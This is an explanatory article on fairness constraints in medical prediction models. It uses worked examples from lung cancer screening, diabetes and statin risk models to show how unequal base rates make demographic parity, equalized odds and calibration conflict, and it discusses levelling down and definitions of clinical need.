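# Fairness constraints and legitimate clinical differences in medical AI

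## What do fairness constraints require, and why do they clash when need differs?

A fairness constraint is a rule that some statistic of an algorithm's decisions must be the same for different groups of people. The statistic might be the share of each group that the algorithm selects, or its error rate in each group. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Much of the work on these constraints developed around lending, hiring and criminal justice, but medicine now uses many algorithms too. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite an estimate that 65 per cent of US hospitals used tools built on prediction models in 2023.

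Fairness constraints are hard to apply in medicine because rates of illness differ between groups. Older people, for example, have more cancer and heart disease than younger people, so an algorithm that finds the patients who need care will select more people from some groups than from others. Sometimes the gap is due to bad records. Where it is real, it may be a legitimate clinical difference, meaning one that justifies different decisions. Requiring equal selection rates then takes care away from people who need it or gives it to people who don't. This conflict is mostly a result of arithmetic, but deciding what to do about it is an ethical question.

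### How a score becomes a decision

A clinical prediction model takes inputs about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and past diagnoses, and returns a predicted risk between 0 and 1. Developers build the model from the records of earlier patients and choose a recorded outcome, called the label, for it to predict. The label is a proxy for what the hospital wants to know, and it may be a less accurate proxy for one group than for another (label bias). The hospital then offers the intervention, such as a place in a lung cancer screening programme, to every new patient whose predicted risk is above a decision threshold.

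In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) distinguish a patient's score from the patient's true risk. The true risk is the share of people with the condition among all those whose recorded inputs are identical to the patient's. A score is meant to approximate the true risk, but some scores are only loosely related to it. The true risk itself depends on what the chart contains, so two patients with identical charts have the same true risk even if one is ill and the other is well.

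Where should the threshold go? Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, use a short cost-benefit argument. Set the full cost of screening one person at 1, counting the time off work as well as the test itself, and suppose that detecting a case of diabetes is worth r times as much. Someone whose risk is p pays 1 for certain and gains r with probability p. The expected gain from screening is

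p × r − 1

which is positive exactly when p > 1/r. Coots and colleagues take r = 70. That puts the threshold at about 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent that current guidelines suggest.

Doctors have had a version of this rule since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), though the classic version keeps its books differently. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a net harm H to a patient who does not. Treating is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

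p > 1/(1 + B/H)

The two rules agree because in the screening version a sick person gains r but also loses 1, so B = r − 1 and H = 1, and the formula reduces to 1/r.

Any threshold implies a value judgement. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5 per cent threshold, which makes sense only for someone who thinks that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating needlessly. People disagree about how to weigh these harms. When Djulbegovic and colleagues build patients' preferences into the rule, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the usual weight has twice the usual threshold.

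Nothing in the formula refers to the patient's group. If r is the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and patients at equal risk get equal treatment whatever their race or age. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this is often a better notion of fairness than any of the formal constraints, provided that the risk estimates are as accurate as possible. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the same benefit at every age, and that a more detailed analysis might count quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health-related quality of life), which would let r, and so the threshold, vary with age.

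Scarcity would also raise the threshold for screening. Coots and colleagues estimate that it would be about 6 per cent if the US could screen only the riskiest half of its population for diabetes. Everyone with a risk between 1.5 and 6 per cent would then miss a worthwhile test, so it would matter much more who was left out.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

This section uses A for a patient's group, Y for need (1 if the patient needs the intervention, 0 if not), S for the predicted risk and D for the decision (1 if the patient gets the intervention). The share of group a that gets the intervention is P(D = 1 | A = a).

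Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The parity formula does not include Y, so an auditor can check parity without finding out who was really ill. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity because it is easy to audit. Critics object to the omission of Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, complain that an institution can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They add that where group and outcome are correlated, parity rules out even a perfect classifier, one that selects everybody in need and nobody else.

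The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* describes a softer form of demographic parity, called conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates across groups only among people who match on some further feature that justifies a difference. The requirement therefore depends on which features justify a difference. If the feature is need itself, the condition becomes equalized odds.

Equalized odds is the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed in place of parity. Among patients who need the intervention, the same share of each group must get it, and the same goes for patients who do not need it:

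P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this share is the true positive rate (TPR). Subtracting it from 1 gives the false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients in need whom the algorithm misses. With y = 0, it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of patients without need whom the algorithm selects. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because its TPR is 100 per cent and its FPR is zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only that the TPR be equal across groups. To impose equalized odds on a score that does not satisfy it, they give each group its own threshold and sometimes make the decision partly random.

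Calibration within groups concerns the score itself. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, 10 per cent should turn out to have the condition, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if a score is not calibrated within each group, a decision-maker has a clear reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Coots and colleagues found this problem in a diabetes model that left out race. Asian American patients with a predicted risk of 1 per cent had the disease about 2 per cent of the time. Calibration is also hard to check once a model is in use, because using it changes the outcomes. If doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients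 fall ill and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

Calibration is also a weak guarantee. Suppose 20 per cent of 80-year-olds and 2 per cent of 40-year-olds need some intervention, and a model gives every 80-year-old a risk of 20 per cent and every 40-year-old a risk of 2 per cent. The model is perfectly calibrated within both groups, but it cannot distinguish the 80-year-olds who need the intervention from those who don't. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with the example of redlining, in which a bank scores loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.

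### What demographic parity costs

The share of a group that has the need is its base rate, which here is 20 per cent for patients aged 80 and 2 per cent for patients aged 40. With 1,000 patients of each age, a perfect classifier selects 200 older patients and 20 younger ones. This violates demographic parity. If the hospital keeps its 220 places and gives each group the same number, each gets 110. Even if the hospital knows exactly who is ill, 90 older patients in need go without the intervention, and 90 younger patients get it without needing it.

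| | Aged 80, perfect classifier | Aged 40, perfect classifier | Aged 80, parity | Aged 40, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 200 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| In need but missed | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Selected without need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Selected patients who are in need | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

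Changing the number of places does not help. With 20 places for each group, nobody has an unnecessary intervention, but 180 older patients who need one miss out. With 200 places for each group, nobody misses out, but 180 younger patients have an intervention they don't need. With any number in between, the two kinds of error add up to 180.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Suppose the algorithm selects a share q of each group, and one group has base rate p. If q is smaller than p, at least p − q of the group are patients in need who miss out. If q is larger, at least q − p of the group get the intervention without needing it. Either way, the group's error rate is at least the distance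 between p and q. Since q is the same for both groups, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the gap between them, and so do the error rates.

When the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, so under parity it must be at least half the gap in need. Here that is half of 18 percentage points, or 9 per cent, which is the 180 patients in 2,000. Better data cannot lower this minimum, and a real model's error rate will usually be higher because it also makes ordinary mistakes.

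The half-gap figure depends on the groups being equal in size. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients aged 80 and 1,900 aged 40, with the same base rates as before, and selects 2 per cent of each group. All 38 younger patients in need get the intervention, but only 2 of the 20 older patients in need do. The overall error rate is 18 in 2,000, under 1 per cent, which looks very good to anyone who checks only overall accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates still holds, but all 18 points fall on the older patients.

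In practice, auditors allow some difference between selection rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses two common conventions: the rates should differ by less than 0.1, and the lower rate should be at least 0.8 times the higher. The perfect classifier in the example fails both, with a difference of 0.18 and a ratio of 0.1. Permitting a difference of 0.1 lowers the minimum total error, but the two error rates must still add up to at least 8 points, or 80 patients.

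### Equalized odds and unequal base rates

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, the obvious alternative to parity, but no clinical model is perfect. With imperfect models, differing base rates again create a conflict, this time involving the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected patients who really need the intervention.

Take a group of N patients with base rate p. The algorithm correctly selects p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because that is the ratio of wrong to correct selections when a share PPV is correct. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, divide by the (1 − p) × N patients who have no need, and the result is

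FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This identity is central to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). Suppose that, in both age groups, half of the patients an algorithm selects need the intervention (PPV = 0.5) and it misses a fifth of those in need (FNR = 0.2). For the 80-year-olds, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. For the 40-year-olds, p/(1 − p) is about 0.0204, so the false positive rate is about 1.6 per cent. The algorithm therefore wrongly selects 160 of the 800 older patients without need and about 16 of the 980 younger ones. An 80-year-old who doesn't need the intervention is about twelve times as likely to be selected for it as a 40-year-old who doesn't need it.

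It is hard to call that unfair to the old when a selected patient has the same chance of being ill in either group and the algorithm finds the same share of the ill in both. But the hospital cannot meet all the fairness criteria at once. If it instead holds the false negative and false positive rates at 20 per cent in both groups, 212 of the 40-year-olds get the intervention and only 16 of them need it, a PPV of 7.5 per cent against 50 per cent among the 80-year-olds.

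Even a model without flaws can produce this. Suppose the score is calibrated and sorts each group into high and low risk. Of the 80-year-olds, 320 have a risk of 50 per cent and the other 680 about 6 per cent. Of the 40-year-olds, 32 have a risk of 50 per cent and the other 968 about 0.4 per cent. Applying any one threshold between 6 and 50 per cent to both groups reproduces the figures above. The older group has more false positives because it has more people at high risk, half of whom turn out not to need the intervention.

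Corbett-Davies and Goel call this infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed in the group, even when the hospital applies one standard to everyone. To raise the 40-year-olds' false positive rate to 20 per cent, the hospital would have to offer the intervention to about 180 more of them, each at 0.4 per cent risk, and could expect to find less than one additional case.

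Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in equalized odds. A decision-maker who must equalise error rates is worse off with a poor classifier, and so has a reason to collect better data on the groups it serves badly. This argument seems right where better data would improve the predictions, but it has less force where the illness is inherently hard to predict.

Nor can a hospital have demographic parity and equalized odds together. In a group with base rate p, the selection rate is

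TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. Setting the two selection rates equal then leaves

(p₈₀ − p₄₀) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

where p₈₀ and p₄₀ are the two base rates. If they differ, TPR must equal FPR. Patients in need are then no likelier to get the intervention than patients without need, and the score carries no information. Drawing 110 names at random from each age group would satisfy both criteria, and about 24 of the 220 places would go to somebody who needed one. (The even split with perfect knowledge reached 130.) Bargh and colleagues come to the same conclusion by a different route, and an invented bank in their paper shows how harmless the result can look on a dashboard. The bank accepts 30 per cent of mortgage applicants in each of two age groups. It also accepts 30 per cent of those who would repay, and 30 per cent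 of those who would not.

### The impossibility results and their assumptions

These conflicts became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were statistically correct. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova used the identity above to show that, when base rates differ this much, a tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

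Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions and assumes unequal base rates and an imperfect classifier. Strictly, the identity allows an exception, because a test that misses some patients but never selects anyone without need has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so it can have equal error rates while being far from perfect. Requiring that unselected patients be equally likely to be well in both groups removes this exception. The result does not assume a calibrated score, and calibration does not ensure equal PPVs, because PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, and most of those people may be far above it in one group but just above it in the other.

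The companion result for scores comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. They combine calibration within groups with a version of equalized odds for scores, which they call balance: patients in need must have the same average score in both groups, and so must patients without need. Call these averages u for patients in need and v for patients without. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in need there. Divide by the size of the group, and

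(1 − p) × v + p × u = p, or v = p/(1 − p) × (1 − u)

With the example's base rates, v must equal 0.25 × (1 − u) for the 80-year-olds and about 0.02 × (1 − u) for the 40-year-olds. Both equations can hold only if u is 1 and v is 0, which is perfect prediction. For instance, if patients in need have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, calibration requires healthy 80-year-olds to average 0.10 and healthy 40-year-olds to average 0.008.

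So calibration and balance can coexist only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, giving every patient the same score satisfies both, though such a score can't distinguish between patients. The theorem applies to any scores, whether an algorithm or a person assigns them. It also applies whether or not the inputs reveal a patient's group, so neither adding race to a model nor removing it avoids the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. A hospital can still have calibrated scores if it accepts unequal error rates, or it can equalise the error rates without requiring calibration, as Hardt and colleagues do.

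None of this depends on why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their results hold for any process that might have produced the labels. The 20 and 2 per cent could reflect what age does to the body, or partly reflect doctors seldom looking for the condition in 40-year-olds, and the algebra would be the same. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on demographic parity. This is good advice, but the base rates usually come from the same records as the labels.

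## What happens to patients when equal rates are imposed?

Lung cancer screening in the United States shows how equal rates would affect patients. A low-dose CT scan can find cancer early, but it costs money and requires time off work, and a false alarm can lead to a painful biopsy or an operation. Scans are therefore worthwhile only for people at fairly high risk, and risk differs between groups. Black men have the highest rates of lung cancer among American men, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as poor access to health care and exposure to carcinogens.

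*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) used a standard calculator to estimate risk for each participant in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US trial of CT scans. It compared the recommended screening threshold of 2 per cent with the thresholds that would equalise either screening rates or false negative rates.

| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
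|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants above the 2% threshold | 62% | 35% | 36% | 74% |
| Threshold that gives every group a 62% screening rate | 2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of people with lung cancer missed at 2% | 13% | 28% | 44% | 10% |
| Threshold that gives every group a false negative rate of about 15% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

### Equal screening rates

To screen 62 per cent of every group, a clinic would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2 per cent and turn away Black people with risks up to about 2.6 per cent. For every 100 participants in each group, the clinic would scan 27 more Asian people, 26 more Hispanic people and 12 fewer Black people.

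Under the cost-benefit rule p > 1/r, a threshold of 2 per cent means that finding a cancer is worth 50 times the full cost of a scan. Scanning 1,000 Hispanic people at 1.2 per cent risk would find at most 12 cancers, worth 600 scans, so the group would have a net loss equivalent to 400 scans. Turning away 1,000 Black people at 2.5 per cent risk would save 1,000 scans but could leave 25 cancers unfound, worth 1,250 scans. The policy therefore harms some members of all three minority groups and does not affect White participants. The average loss per person is small because everyone affected is fairly close to the threshold, but the loss is very large for the few whose cancers go unfound.

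This argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate in every group and that 2 per cent is the right threshold for everyone. If the calculator underestimated Hispanic people's risk, some of the extra scans would be worthwhile.

Trial participants are not typical of the population, but a later analysis of a national survey found the same conflict. In *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, Young, Katki and colleagues (2025) studied Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked, and ranked them by the days of life each could expect to gain from three annual scans. The American College of Chest Physicians recommends screening people who could expect to gain at least 16.2 days. In the survey, 27 per cent of African American, 20 per cent of White, 9 per cent of Asian American and 7 per cent of Hispanic American people met that cut-off.

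Suppose policymakers instead wanted 36 per cent of each group to qualify, the share of White people who qualify under current national guidelines. The cut-offs would be 5.2 days for Hispanic Americans, 5.6 for Asian Americans, 9.5 for White people and 12.4 for African Americans. A Hispanic American who stood to gain 6 days would get a scan, but an African American who stood to gain 12 would not.

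All four cut-offs are below 16.2 days, so nobody would lose a place that the College's rule gives them. Some African Americans would lose out, however, compared with a single cut-off that admits the same total number of people. That cut-off would be close to 9.5 days, since White people make up 79 per cent of this population. African Americans who stood to gain between about 10 and 12 days would qualify under it, but not under equal rates.

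Young and colleagues also tried equalising benefit, measured as the share of all the life that screening could save in a group. At 65 per cent for every group, a programme would have to screen 285 Hispanic Americans to gain ten years of life, but only 138 African Americans. With the single 16.2-day cut-off, the figures are 164 and 128. These numbers are rough because they come from a model that assumes screening prevents a fifth of lung cancer deaths in every group. But the conflict would remain with different numbers, because the distribution of expected benefit differs between groups. Young and colleagues conclude that choosing between equal treatment of individuals and equal results for groups is a value judgement.

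### Equal false negative rates

Equal false negative rates may seem a better goal, because they concern only people who have cancer. The 2 per cent threshold misses 44 per cent of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10 per cent of Black people with it. Lowering the threshold for Hispanic people to 1.1 per cent would cut their rate to about 15 per cent, benefiting those whose cancers the clinic would then find.

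Imposing equal rates would mean scanning many Hispanic and Asian people for whom the expected drawbacks of a scan outweigh the expected benefits. Black patients would also be worse off, because their threshold would rise to 2.3 per cent and the clinic would miss about 15 per cent of their cancers instead of 10 per cent. Coots and colleagues attribute the unequal error rates to differences in how risk is distributed. About 29 of every 100 Hispanic people with lung cancer have a score between 1.1 and 2 per cent, a range that also contains many people without cancer.

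*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) uses the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to defend equal error rates in allocating care. On this view, people with comparable clinical need should have comparable chances of being correctly prioritised, whatever their group. A Hispanic patient with lung cancer needs treatment as much as a Black patient with lung cancer does, so it seems unfair that the Hispanic patient is over four times as likely to be missed.

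It is hard to decide which patients have comparable need, because a clinic doesn't know who has cancer before it scans them. It knows only their estimated risk, and with the equalising thresholds it would scan a Hispanic person at 1.5 per cent risk and turn away a Black person at 2.2 per cent. A single threshold, which treats people with the same estimated risk alike, seems the better rule for offering scans, because a doctor can act only on what is known at the time. Equal error rates treat people alike based on whether they later turn out to be ill, so they are still useful for checking a model afterwards. A false negative rate of 44 per cent among Hispanic patients is a good reason to ask whether the calculator is missing something about them, such as a risk factor that nobody recorded.

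### Experiments on trained models

The lung cancer analysis changes only the thresholds, not the risk estimates. Developers can also build a fairness constraint into training, which changes the estimates themselves. The largest early test of this in medicine was by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on hospital records from Stanford, a US insurance database and intensive care records from another hospital to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute (age, sex or race).

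A network normally learns by minimising its prediction error. Pfohl and colleagues added a penalty, so that it minimised

prediction error + λ × R

where R measures how far the predictions depart from a fairness criterion and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at zero the network only tries to predict well. As λ grows, it accepts worse predictions in return for more similar scores across groups. In the Stanford data, 4 per cent of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, against 0.6 per cent of those aged 30 to 44, so a network under a strong demographic parity penalty has to hide a nearly sevenfold difference in risk.

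Penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity worsened performance in nearly every group, and performance declined steadily as λ increased. Calibration usually got worse as well. In one case, the equal opportunity penalty nearly eliminated differences in readmission scores between age groups, but the network became much worse at predicting readmission in every age group. In another, a strong penalty slightly widened the gap between men and women that it was supposed to close.

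Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. Some did little damage, and one seemed to help Black patients. In the readmission model, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.66 without the penalty and 0.69 with it. (AUROC is the chance that a patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Without the penalty, it was 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. But the test set contained only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

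Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), concluded that every technical fix for unfairness in these models reduces accuracy. This claim is stronger than the experiments support. Pfohl and colleagues reported cases in which performance hardly changed, and they warned that using penalties rather than strict constraints might exaggerate the trade-off. They also measured performance against recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

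A later experiment on heart disease shows how such a penalty can affect treatment. US guidelines advise doctors to consider statins, which lower cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of events such as heart attack and stroke exceeds 7.5 per cent, and high-intensity statins when it exceeds 20 per cent. Using data on 25,619 people from six long-running US studies, researchers trained one risk model in the usual way and others with a penalty for unequal error rates among Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

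In the most successful penalised model, the spread of false positive rates at the lower threshold shrank by about two-fifths. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.822 instead of 0.827, but its risk figures were no longer accurate. Patients with a predicted risk of 7.5 per cent had a real risk of about 4 per cent, and those with a predicted risk of 20 per cent had a real risk of about 44 per cent. The second estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its range is 33 per cent. In the ordinary model, the real risks were about 6 and 19 per cent. A doctor who followed the guidelines with the penalised model would offer statins to people whose risk was too low to need them, and would wait too long before considering the strongest treatment.

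The same researchers tried the opposite approach and recalibrated the ordinary model separately for each group. This made the 7.5 per cent threshold more accurate but nearly doubled the differences in false negative rates at that threshold. Recalibration did not help at 20 per cent, perhaps because few people in the data were at such high risk.

In the most recent test, from September 2026, Narla applied a constraint after training, using a popular tool that sets separate thresholds for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which applies the same tool to treatment for opioid addiction, explains that it sometimes decides partly at random. Two patients of the same race with the same score can therefore get different decisions.

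Only one of Narla's eight evaluations concerned health care. It used a US survey of 15,830 people, and the models predicted who would use a lot of medical care. Under a demographic parity constraint, the gap between racial groups' selection rates fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percentage points in one model and from 9.2 to 1.3 in another. In a third model, a random forest, the gap rose from 8.9 to 25.3 points. The tool had set its thresholds using records that the forest had almost memorised, and those thresholds did not work on new people. When Narla set the thresholds on separate records, the forest's gap also fell, from 8.6 to 3.7 points.

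The three models lost between 7 and 13 percentage points of accuracy. Part of this loss was not due to the constraint, because the tool also optimized for a different definition of accuracy than the models had originally used. All three gaps were already under the common 10-point limit before the constraint was applied, so an auditor using that limit would have had no reason to intervene. We also can't tell from the experiment whether patients in need were better or worse off, since people who use a lot of care are not always the people who need it most.

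### Levelling down

When equal screening rates raise the threshold for giving Black patients a lung scan from 2 to 2.6 per cent, nobody else benefits. Lung scans are not rationed like donor kidneys, so turning away a Black patient doesn't free a scan for someone who was waiting. Philosophers call this levelling down: reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that standard fairness methods often level down.

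A hypothetical system for predicting lung cancer misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can first move some of the Black patients it was least sure about from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, finding more cancers no longer justifies the extra false alarms, though a gap between the groups may remain. The developers can still close the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The two groups' rates of missed cancers then match, but the system misses more cancers in white patients than before, and no Black patient is better off.

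Software tends to take this second step because a fairness measure usually limits the difference between groups but not the level of performance in either. A system that finds 60 per cent of cancers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity just as well as one that finds 90 per cent in both. Among the models that satisfy the measure, developers usually pick the most accurate. Accuracy falls least when the predictions that change are uncertain ones, and both groups contain patients with uncertain predictions. Bringing the groups together somewhere in the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way.

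Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits on standard income and credit data and found this pattern in both, with gains for one group and losses for the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the losses were avoidable. Levelling down is also hard to spot in published results, because researchers often report only the gap between groups. An auditor needs to see each group's rate before and after the constraint.

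Levelling down is less likely if the model can't identify a patient's group, or if developers check error rates only on the training data. But the result can be worse, because performance may then fall in every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods lowered performance in every group, and the equalized odds penalties that Pfohl and colleagues tested had much the same effect on hospital predictions. If a hospital has a fixed number of places, a place that one group loses can go to another, and the question becomes who should get it.

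Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. For example, a developer might require the system to find at least 85 per cent of cancers in every group, without requiring equal rates across groups. In the lung cancer data, this would leave the Black and White thresholds at about 2 per cent, so Black patients would keep their scans. But it would still lower the Hispanic threshold to about 1.1 per cent, and many low-risk people would have scans that do them more harm than good on average. Minimum rates therefore solve only part of the problem in medicine, because more care can leave patients worse off.

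### The case for parity

Since a demographic parity check needs no label, it can catch label bias that other checks miss. Suppose an illness affects 10 per cent of each of two groups, and doctors have diagnosed everyone who has it in the first group but only half of those in the second. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will select 10 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. It will pass a test of equalized odds, because that test uses the same diagnoses, but a parity check would reveal the difference in selection rates.

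Requiring equal selection rates could make sense if we knew that the illness was equally common in both groups. A parity check can't establish that, because it would give the same result if the second group really had half as much illness, in which case equal rates would be a mistake. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a survey that tests everyone. Developers who have such evidence can often use it to correct the label, which is better than equalizing selection rates because it also helps the model find the right patients. Parity might be a reasonable stopgap until they do.

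Comparing rates can also reveal rules that exclude people, as it did with the US lung screening guidelines. Since 2021, the guidelines have recommended scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. In a study of 105,261 people with a history of smoking, *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* found that African Americans' eligibility, relative to how often they got lung cancer, was 53 per cent lower than White people's. The smoking requirement probably explains much of this gap. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* (Landy, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports that African Americans have higher risks of lung cancer despite smoking less, and they develop it at younger ages. In the survey that Young and colleagues used, 60 per cent of African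 Americans who currently smoked did not meet the 20-year requirement, compared with 34 per cent of White people.

This supports treating unequal rates as a warning sign, though even then the useful comparison took account of how common the cancer was in each group. Replacing the smoking rule with individual risk estimates narrowed the gap. This remedy would be hard to combine with a parity constraint, because African Americans are more likely than White people to qualify under the 16.2-day rule (27 against 20 per cent), and a requirement of equal rates would forbid that. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* similarly argues that all differences in a model's performance or results deserve ethical attention, but that they do not all carry the same weight.

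Some people defend equal rates as a way to make up for past neglect. Landy and colleagues have a proposal with a similar aim. It addresses a problem with the life-gained model, which estimates less benefit from screening for people who are likely to die soon of something else. African Americans have a lower life expectancy, partly because of poor access to care and past discrimination, so a person could be refused a scan because of earlier injustice. To prevent this, Landy and colleagues calculate life expectancy twice for each member of a minority group, once with the person's own race and once as if the person were White, and use whichever gives the larger benefit. Coots and colleagues describe the proposal as ensuring that minority groups are screened at least as often as White people, but it is more limited than that.

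This change increased African American eligibility by 13 per cent and made nobody ineligible, but it did not make the rates equal. Hispanic and Asian Americans already have lower death rates than similar White people, so the substitution does little to increase their eligibility, and they remain much less likely to qualify. Landy and colleagues also warn against lowering the cut-off for groups with little to gain, because people in those groups would still be exposed to the harms of screening.

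The African Americans whom the proposal makes eligible can expect to gain less than 16.2 days, because the calculation assumes a longer life expectancy than they have. Policymakers might reasonably accept this drawback to avoid penalising people twice. But the proposal corrects one specific injustice, and equal screening rates would have worked against that correction by reducing African American eligibility.

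The argument from past neglect is stronger where treatment is scarce, because a place that one group gives up can benefit another. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in who receives donor kidneys, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. They think policymakers should make that choice openly rather than through an equation that makes Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are, because doctors also use the equation's estimate of kidney function to decide on other treatment.

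## When does a difference between groups count as a legitimate clinical difference?

The lung screening studies measured need both by a person's risk of cancer and by the days of life that scans could add. These measures can give different results, since a frail 80-year-old may have a high risk of cancer but little to gain from finding it. Whether two groups differ in need therefore depends partly on the definition of need, which health economists and philosophers dispute.

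### What it means to need care

Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, compared four ways of dividing a health budget: equally per person, in proportion to need, in proportion to people's initial health, and in proportion to how much they could benefit. They argued that all four produce anomalies and inequity. Part of the difficulty is that "need" has several meanings, and Culyer, in *Equality of what in health policy*, separates three of them:

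- **Ill health.** The sicker patient has the greater need.
- **Capacity to benefit.** The patient with the greater need is the one whose health would improve more with care, compared with what would happen without it.
- **The resources required to exhaust that capacity.** Need is the amount of care, measured in money, beyond which more care would not improve the patient's health.

Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, defends the resource definition. On this view, someone with a severe disease that no treatment can relieve is very ill but does not need health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels instead judged need by how far illness restricts the opportunities a person would normally have. Culyer objects that a patient could then need care that does nothing. But the resource definition also oddly implies that a patient's need grows when the price of the treatment rises.

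Culyer compares two imaginary patients, Charlie and Dawn, who are equally ill and would cost the same to treat fully. Their needs are therefore equal, whether measured by ill health or by the resources required. But treatment would restore Dawn to full health and help Charlie only modestly, so Dawn has the greater capacity to benefit. If the hospital spends the same on both, Dawn ends up healthier.

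The definitions differ even more if Charlie starts out sicker. Suppose Charlie's health is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and $60,000 of care would raise it to 40. Dawn's health is 60, and $10,000 of care would raise it to 90. The hospital has $35,000, and each patient's health improves in proportion to spending.

| How the hospital spends $35,000 | Charlie's final health | Dawn's final health | Total gain |
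|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest patient first | 36 | 60 | 6 |
| Greatest capacity to benefit first | 34 | 90 | 34 |
| In proportion to the resources each needs | 35 | 75 | 20 |

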